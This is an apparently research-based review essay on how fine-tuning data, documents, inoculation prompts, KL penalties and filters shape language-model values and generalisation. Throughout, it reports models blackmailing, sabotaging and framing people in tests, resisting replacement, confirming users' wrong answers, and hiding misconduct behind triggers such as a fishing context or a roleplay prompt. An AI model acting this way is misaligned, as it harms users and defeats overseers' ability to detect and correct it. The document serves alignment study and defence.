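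Explaining a rule narrows the ways it can be read. The rule "Keep correcting a false belief when the user insists" could be read as a reason to ignore a nurse who quotes new guidance. If the spec adds that the aim is for users to base decisions on sound information, ignoring her no longer fits that aim. A subrule about nurses would also cover this case, but only if the developer had thought of it.

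### Near-copies of the test

The example answers can also include reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several different datasets and compared the results on the same blackmail, sabotage and framing tests as in their experiment with unused tools. The original model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

The first training examples were near-copies of the tests. Claude generated scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the model being trained wrote the answers. A judge removed the transcripts in which the model chose the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts (30 million tokens) reduced misconduct only to 15 per cent, even though every one showed good behaviour.

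For the next version, Kutasov and colleagues used similar scenarios but had the model write its answers under an extra system prompt, which they deleted before training. The most effective prompt was an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, to act openly and within society's rules, and to leave final decisions to people. The model still refused to misbehave, but it spent more words on ethical obligations. In one of the original answers, it turns down sabotage in a couple of sentences after a long analysis of the assistant's goals, whereas in one of the new answers it works through its objections to falsifying records and looks for a legitimate way to raise the problem. Training on the new answers cut misconduct to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 per cent.

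Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their comparison supports this, but the two sets of answers also differed in other ways. The model wrote the original answers under ordinary conditions, so they were already fairly probable and training on them changed the weights little. Answers written under an extra prompt are less probable once the prompt is removed, so training on them changes the weights more, whatever they contain. The extra prompt encouraged openness and deference as well as reasoning. Training on answers that were equally unexpected and equally long, but gave no reasons, would separate these effects.

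### Advice to people with dilemmas

The most efficient training set was Kutasov and colleagues' "difficult advice" data, which consists of chats about users' ethical dilemmas. In each chat, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to relax a rule that requires human approval for large automated defences. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests faster automatic action for steps that are easy to reverse.

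Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies with reasoned answers. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted and revised a user's problem, answered it under a system prompt based on Anthropic's constitution (the company's account of how Claude should think and behave), and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

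| Version of the advice data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| All stages | about 1% |
| Without revising the user's problem | 2% |
| Without rewriting the answer | 19% |

The data did almost no good without the final rewriting. This is surprising, because the first drafts already came from a prompt that encouraged constitutional answers, and a similar prompt had been enough to make the near-copies effective. Rewriting could have improved the advice, the reasons for it, or both. Kutasov and colleagues did not test these separately, so the result is strong evidence that the quality of the answers matters, but weaker evidence that the reasons account for the improvement.

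### Why passing the test proved so little

The blackmail scenario was useful to Kutasov and colleagues because Claude's training contained nothing like it, so a failure there suggested that the model might also fail in other unfamiliar, untested situations. Training on near-copies of the scenario improves the score because the model has practised it, and the score is then no longer evidence of how the model would behave in those other situations.

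Their other measurements support this. Training on bare near-copies did not reduce misconduct on a broader automated assessment, which tests for bad behaviour in other scenarios. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best on that assessment's overall measure, ahead of models trained on about 30 and 85 million tokens of near-copies. The same gap appears in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its training included near-copies and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

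Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, while Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 per cent of runs. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good character because its training included near-copies of the test. Later models' scores are stronger evidence, though their developers also chose methods partly by watching this test. Similarly, if someone trains a model on 200 versions of the conversation about colds and then tests it on colds, a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave on other subjects.

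### Documents without matching examples

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. They suspected that Claude was treating the blackmail scenario as the opening of a drama and acting like an AI from science fiction, so they tried to change what the model expects of AI characters. The stories did not mention blackmail. Many described how the character set boundaries or handled criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the conversations that followed were general.

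They also compared formats by turning each document into a user's question and an answer with the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the question-and-answer versions, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on the documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

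Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had found a similar effect by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1 per cent of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a temptation and chooses well. Models trained with these documents picked the bad option in 9 per cent of multiple-choice scenarios, compared with 45 per cent for models trained without them. The improvement was as large on scenarios that no document had covered. After ordinary training as an assistant, and with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were 9 per cent with the documents and 34 per cent without.

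OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini and got a largely negative result. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason from supervised examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and related questions, with no safety training.

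On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. In ordinary chats, the good and bad documents had similar effects on most tests, and both models did at least as well as the one with no documents. On tasks where the model acts on its own, such as programming problems with no honest solution, the models' average scores did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning changed behaviour more than the documents did.

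Some results were the opposite of what was expected. On a test of concern for human welfare, for example, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of AI misconduct more prominent, which could help a model learn good behaviour later. If so, some of the benefit in other studies may come from the documents' topic rather than the reasons in them. A control using documents that discuss the same dilemmas without reaching a conclusion would test this.

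### Traits in Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 on an attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits. Its researchers generated documents describing a world in which Gemini had the traits, and example conversations in which the assistant displayed them when users asked for difficult advice. They tested the model in long conversations with a deluded therapy client, on tasks that reward breaking rules, under threats to replace it, and against an auditor that pressed it for five turns to violate a trait.

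The conversations improved behaviour on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. The documents helped on most tests, often adding to the gains from the conversations. The successful versions kept about the same general ability, but they came only after many weeks of failed attempts with documents, and some of those attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to work better than starting from a finished assistant, which could lose its ability to chat or use tools.

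In the early attempts, models could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. A developer who asks a model about its values may therefore mistake recall for a change in behaviour. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues noticed that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

The model learned habits from the conversations as well as traits. To teach good judgement about when to act, the researchers wrote examples in which the assistant asks the user to clarify a vague request. The model then asked for clarification even when a user wanted to know what 1 + 1 is. Each example was sensible, but the set included no clear requests to balance them. Stating reasons in the data carries the same risk, because a model that learns from 200 answers explaining why honesty matters may give that explanation to every user, whether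 or not it is relevant.

To catch such habits before training, Google DeepMind used a language model to find and count repeated patterns in batches of examples. One pattern was opening by validating the user's feelings. Removing the examples with this pattern lowered the rate of such openings from 26 to 20 per cent, but the model confirmed delusions about as often as before. This is some evidence against the idea that sympathetic openings lead to agreement, though most of the habit remained.

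### When a few examples point the other way

Baines and colleagues tested the less favourable half of the Bayesian prediction. They wrote two sets of documents about an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. In one set the clerks follow a fair-allocation charter, and in the other they maximise profit. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens from one set or the other, then on 8,192 assignments consistent with both motives. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the profit documents chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

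Replacing 164 of the assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive reversed this. The charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, though, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

The same weakness appeared, less severely, when Baines and colleagues rebuilt the self-preservation experiment. Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 6 per cent of runs after training on documents and clean conversations. When 2 per cent of the conversations were reversed, it misbehaved in 31 per cent of runs, compared with 65 per cent without the documents. Its misconduct returned to the original level when 20 per cent were reversed, while Qwen3's did so only at 80 per cent. Li and colleagues had reported less sensitivity to reversed conversations, but their curve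 for Qwen2.5 started at about 50 per cent misconduct instead of the 5 per cent in their main result, so it had little room to rise.

Four careless answers among the 200 health conversations would also be 2 per cent, but it is unclear whether they would do as much damage, because the Bayesian calculation depends on the number of conflicting examples, not their share. If each example has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, four change the odds by a factor of about five, while 164 change them by a factor of about 10^29.

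Documents describing a behaviour were also a poor substitute for examples of it in the fine-tune. The assignments covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, documents raised the larger model's compliance from 19 to 53 per cent and that of a 27-billion-weight Gemma from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains were smaller when the documents described those clauses without working through cases. In a similar experiment with an invented programming language, training the larger model on four of the language's rules reduced how often it used four others, which it knew from documents, from 75 to 50 per cent of the time.

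These tests cover rules and stated aims more than reasons. The charter documents describe the clerk's goal as following the charter but give no argument that the charter is right, and nothing explains why a programming language should end its lines with two semicolons. Explained values might carry over better to missing cases, as they did in the comparison of specs, but nobody has tested them in this setting.

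### What differs between the studies

| Study | Subject of the documents | Example conversations | Later training | Effect on tests unlike the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A spec and its reasons | Follow the spec | None | Misconduct falls to 5–7% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | A constitution and stories | General | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Blackmail falls from 65% to 19%; gains last |
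| OpenAI | Fictional AIs facing temptation | Reasoning tasks | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | No consistent effect |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's traits | Show the traits | None | Improvement on most tests |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter or profit | Fit both motives, or 2% conflict | None in the main test | Charter followed 90% of the time, or 13% |

Much of the disagreement fits the pattern that documents help most when the later examples agree with them or can at least be read as agreeing. Li and colleagues and Google DeepMind followed the documents with conversations that showed the same values. OpenAI followed them with mathematics and code, which gave the model no chance to connect the stories with its own behaviour. Its result is therefore close to what Li and colleagues found for documents alone, which did far less than documents and conversations together.

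The effect of training documents also depends on later training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on their test after training on about 3,000 documents, compared with 40 per cent after training on example conversations. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The documents also supplied 27 times as many relevant tokens as the conversations, so the original gap is weak evidence about which format is better. In the shipping experiments, the charter documents raised one Gemma model's compliance by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments.

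The constitution results fit this pattern less well, because those documents worked even when only general conversations came after them. They described Claude itself, while OpenAI's documents described fictional systems with other names, and the later reinforcement learning on Claude rewarded harmless behaviour. Either difference could explain the contrast. Swapping the documents between the two training programmes would show which difference matters, but neither company has published such a test.

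For a set of 200 conversations, including reasons in the answers is more practical than training on millions of tokens of documents. Those reasons would need to explain why the assistant follows the policy. The health answers already explain that viruses cause colds, which supports the fact but doesn't show why the assistant corrects the user. An answer could add that a parent who blames the weather may not think to keep a sick child away from a newborn. That suggests concern for the user much more than a love of contradiction, and it gives the model no reason to correct someone who is right. None of these studies tested this on a conversational manner with so few examples, and even the scaling curve starts at 1,250 examples.

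## Whether a stance can be kept to its intended place

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality. Until March 2026 one of the choices was "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training for this personality gave ChatGPT a habit of mentioning goblins that extended beyond the personality.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. When OpenAI checked again after GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Per reply, the word was about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it.

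OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 per cent of the data sets in its audit, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt as in samples with it.

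Mentions can increase by the same proportion with and without the prompt and still be far more common with it. For example, both rates would quadruple if mentions went from 1 to 4 per hundred replies with the prompt and from 1 to 4 per ten thousand without it. The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality but remained far more common within it.

The model's own answers then spread the habit. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model wrote more of them. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words even more likely. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

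OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. The explanation is based on training records, without a comparison run that left out the reward. But it is plausible, because in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, small models that learned to mention goblins under one system prompt then did so under others.

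### Mixing in ordinary examples

The simplest way to contain a stance is to mix ordinary conversations into the training data. Graham and colleagues tried this with their economics models, adding one general assistant example for each slanted answer. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed measurably from the original on all ten political subjects. The right-leaning model kept much less of its shift and differed measurably on only two.

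The starting model may explain the difference. GPT-4.1 leans left. If the general answers also leaned left, they would have opposed the rightward shift more than the leftward one. Repeating the experiment with general answers from a model that leans right would test this.

Mixing harmless examples into the training data can also hide a behaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. None of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. However, 8.7 per cent of answers were misaligned when the experimenters changed "bored on a road trip" to "bored on a fishing trip", as were 4.3 per cent of answers to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

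Fish appeared in every harmful recipe and in no harmless one, so the examples supported a link between fish and harm. Insecure code mixed with helpful chat caused misconduct mainly in a code-like template, even when the insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. At that proportion, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 25 per cent of its answers in the template were misaligned.

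Training on good examples afterwards worked better but did not remove the misalignment completely. After training on 10,000 helpful chats, a GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the code-like template, the rate was 0.41 per cent, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

### Penalising change elsewhere

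A developer can also change the loss so that the model pays a price for altering its behaviour outside the intended subject. The usual price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If *A* is a set of *N* conversations on which the model should stay as it was, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{(x,y) \in A} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

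$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

θ₀ stands for the original weights, *v* runs over all possible next tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model would open a reply about tax with "Yes" 70 per cent of the time and "No" 30 per cent. That token adds about 0.12 to the sum if fine-tuning moves these probabilities to 90 and 10 per cent, and nothing if they stay the same.

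In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested the KL penalty on a deliberately difficult task. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to confine the harm to medicine. Adding these examples to the training mix did not protect the model's answers to general questions. Giving them extra weight protected those answers, but the model learned less of the medical behaviour. Using the examples for a KL penalty gave a better trade-off. Another team independently reached the same conclusion with the same medical data.

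One likely reason is that a model can fit 300 fixed answers by learning those answers, without keeping the attitude behind them. The penalty compares the probabilities of every possible next token, so each example carries more information about the original model. However, a commenter on the post pointed out that training on answers sampled from the original model should push in much the same direction as the penalty. Part of the advantage may depend on whether the original model wrote the 300 answers.

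Azarbal and colleagues also studied an unintended stance. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at arithmetic, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected, mainly in mathematics and to a lesser extent about capital cities and medicine. The health conversations have the opposite flaw, because their users are always wrong.

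To repair the model, they used examples in which the assistant corrects users about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples and a method that removes the part of each training step that conflicts with them both looked promising, but the results varied a lot over six runs. The examples mainly protected the subjects they resembled. For instance, only corrections about divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong divisors. A developer who wants to protect conversations about history should therefore include some history in the examples.

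Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed the penalty on the fine-tuning data, so it restrained the behaviour the model was meant to learn. They compared it with other methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using four sets of bad examples about code, law, medicine and security. The table averages their results over the four sets, with one training run for each.

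| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Steering towards "evil" during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| 5% random good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

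The penalty removed most of the spread, but it also nearly halved what the model learned about the subject it was trained on. The loss was greater on a harmless task in which symbols such as the plus sign had new meanings. Models given ordinary fine-tuning solved 30 to 38 per cent of these problems, while the model trained with the penalty solved at most 1 per cent. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so the damage probably depends on how far the new behaviour departs from the old.

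Selected examples gave the best combination. For each candidate answer, Kaczér and colleagues compared the loss under the original model with the average loss under several models that had already become misaligned. The score is the difference divided by the original loss, so an answer with a loss of 1.0 under the original model and an average of 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. High-scoring answers are ones a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. Many were refusals, which made the model less coherent, so the researchers removed the refusals.

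Even random examples worked well here at 5 per cent of the training set, or about 270 examples, whereas Azarbal and colleagues had used more to no effect. The choice of examples probably explains much of the difference, since a more varied safety set also worked better in the earlier experiments. Azarbal and colleagues also counted much milder lapses as misaligned. Both teams tried to contain dangerous advice, so it is unclear how well the same methods would contain a political slant or a habit of correcting people.

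### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting means requesting the unwanted trait in the training prompt so that the model does not learn it as a default. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with answers to school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capital letters in its answers to unrelated prompts.

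The researchers then placed the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training conversation and left the answers unchanged. Tested without the instruction, the new model replied in English, often still in capitals. When the training instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model replied in lower-case Spanish.

This may work because the gradient step pushes less on a token that is already probable. Suppose the first Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05, so training puts little pressure on the model to use more Spanish in general. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more probable, so the weights still have to change to produce them.

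Other experiments support this account. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors reduced the broad misconduct caused by training on insecure code, while a very similar prompt that did not mention errors had no such effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. A prompt that relied on this invented fact worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

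For misconduct, they used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which greatly reduced the spread from insecure code, from examples of cheating on tasks and from odd aesthetic tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same technique and found that it reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of useful skills. But in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, it lowered misaligned answers to general questions only from 18.8 to 11.5 per cent, although it worked better in a larger model.

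Suppose the writer of the 200 health conversations was accurate but tended to lecture. The developer could put "You lecture your users" in the training prompt and remove it before release. If the method worked as it did with Spanish, the model would correct people without lecturing them. The prompt should not mention correction, or the model might not learn to correct people either.

The trait can return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 answers that match Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples and trained GPT-4.1 on them under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, nine of the ten resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without the instruction did so 31 per cent of the time. When the experimenters restored the instruction, the rate was close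 to 100 per cent. In some of the models, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back.

Training a model on its own answers reduced this problem. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions from either its own false answers or a Qwen model's. Under the exact training prompt, 11.6 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on Qwen's. After training on its own answers, prompts that only resembled the training prompt had no measurable effect.

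A fixed prompt may also confine everything the model learns under it, regardless of the prompt's meaning. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that this accounts for part of inoculation's apparent success. A model that has seen Spanish only after one particular sentence may associate Spanish with that sentence. Varying the prompt's wording across examples sometimes restored good traits that inoculation had suppressed, but it often restored the bad ones too. Tan and colleagues' near-identical prompt was just as fixed but had no protective effect, which is evidence that the meaning also matters.

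### When clean examples strengthen a cue

Contrasting examples teach a model when to show a behaviour, but the model may rely on any feature that separates the examples with the behaviour from those without it. In small models, contrast can even bring out a behaviour that the original examples barely taught. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all beginning with the same person's first name and answered with outdated bird names. When later prompts contained that first name, the model sounded like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1 per cent of its replies. They then added 20,000 requests that began with other people's names and were answered with modern bird names. The rate rose to 71.9 per cent with the original first name and stayed low with others.

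The same thing happened on a smaller scale with inoculation. When all 970 training examples showed cheating under an inoculation prompt, misaligned answers under that prompt peaked at 6.7 per cent. When only 20 per cent of the examples did, and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the peak was 15.7 per cent. This increase appeared only when the inoculation prompt was present.

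Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while keeping its coefficients small. In the examples with the trait, the task and the cue always occur together, so either could account for it. The task is the larger feature, and a small coefficient on it fits the data at little cost. The model therefore links the trait to naming birds, and an ordinary conversation that contains only the cue shows almost nothing. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the cue as the better explanation. The share of the trait that then appears in ordinary conversations with the cue is

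$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where *n*<sub>p</sub> is the number of examples with the trait and *n*<sub>c</sub> the number of clean ones. The value of *q* runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the task, to 1, when they match it exactly. The constants *a* and *c* express how strongly training resists a change in the coefficients for the task and the cue. The table uses the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 50 and 1,500, with 5,000 trait examples.

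| Clean examples | Match to the task (*q*) | Share of the trait shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 76% |

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. General instruction data had no effect in the bird experiment but slightly strengthened the cue in the cheating experiment. The formula doesn't explain why enough trait examples can teach the behaviour without any clean ones. The evidence comes from two small language models and a simple image classifier, all trained on purpose-built data, so the effect may be weaker or absent in larger models.

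For the health developer, the danger is accidental cues. If all 200 conversations open with "I heard that" and thousands of ordinary health chats do not, the model may learn to correct only people who use the phrase. Using the phrase equally often in both kinds of conversation would remove the cue. Clarke and colleagues similarly suggest standardising templates and other marks of origin before mixing data from several sources, but they have not tested this.

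### Deleting examples or replacing their answers

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) found that filtering out examples that teach a model something unwanted often works surprisingly badly. It follows up Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which made filtering look especially promising for Gemini because it attributes most of the model's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with little contribution from reinforcement learning.

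The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026 and often resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits were much weaker when other developers' models had answered the same prompts.

They then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two available answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the ones from the Olmo data removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts that had led to role-play.

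Replacing an answer shows the model another way to behave, while deleting one leaves the model to generalise from the rest of the data. Google DeepMind could not tell whether the other 9,266 answers, which still came from Gemini, suggested the same sort of assistant or contained milder versions of the trait that the filter missed.

A third possibility is subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model trained on lists of numbers from another model that liked owls came to like owls too. The effect depends on both models having started from the same weights. The two Gemini models did not, so it is an unlikely explanation here.

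Replacing the answers in a training set doesn't remove every unwanted trait. Gemini also expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and this depended more on which prompts were in the training set than on who had answered them. To remove a trait like that, a developer would need to change the prompts.

If ten of the 200 health answers are curt, the developer should rewrite them to be polite before considering deleting them. The goblin case cannot show how much filtering achieves on its own, because OpenAI also removed the reward.

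### Looking for drift before release

Developers can look for unwanted changes inside the model or in its answers. To check inside the model, they run the original and fine-tuned versions on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. They can compare the difference with known directions for traits such as sycophancy. They can also find changes they didn't think to look for by steering the model with an amplified version of the difference and reading what it writes. For example, if the model starts writing about cats in response to neutral requests, the training data probably involved cats.

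Kaplan reviews several internal monitors. Nghiem and colleagues (2026) trained one on four kinds of fine-tuning data, and it distinguished harmful from harmless training almost perfectly on three other kinds. It detected a significant change at about the time the answers became measurably worse, so it gave little advance warning. All such monitors need access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model do not have.

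Kaplan's own test uses only a model's answers and borrows its method from the calibration of laboratory scales. It first compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so the apparent drift between them measures the noise. It then measures models trained on known shares of harmful advice, to establish how small a change it can detect. When the test finds no change, the report includes how large a change it could have missed.

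Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. He worded each question six ways but counts 30 independent questions per trait, not 180. In his experiments, the test showed no shift in unchanged models and reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Variation in the model's answers added more noise than the judge did, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge would. In a preliminary run, a single score combining seven traits did not change, although two of the traits clearly had.

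The internal and behavioural checks agreed for Llama but not for the Qwen model whose reasoning hid its misconduct. Qwen's activations moved steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, but with reasoning switched on, its answers changed visibly only at 90 per cent. A developer with access to the activations could have seen the change at lower shares.

A shift of a few points is still large compared with some of the risks. After the 10,000 helpful chats, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code misbehaved in 0.41 per cent of its answers when the code-like template was present. If the answers were independent, a test of 300 of them would have a 29 per cent chance of finding no misconduct with the template, and would probably find none without it.

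The health developer should therefore test the model with and without the features of the training data, including the system prompt, the usual opening phrase and the answer format. For each test, the developer should also ask the original model the same questions twice, to measure how much its answers vary by chance. If the fine-tuned model contradicts correct users only when they begin with "I heard that", the developer knows which training conversations to rewrite.
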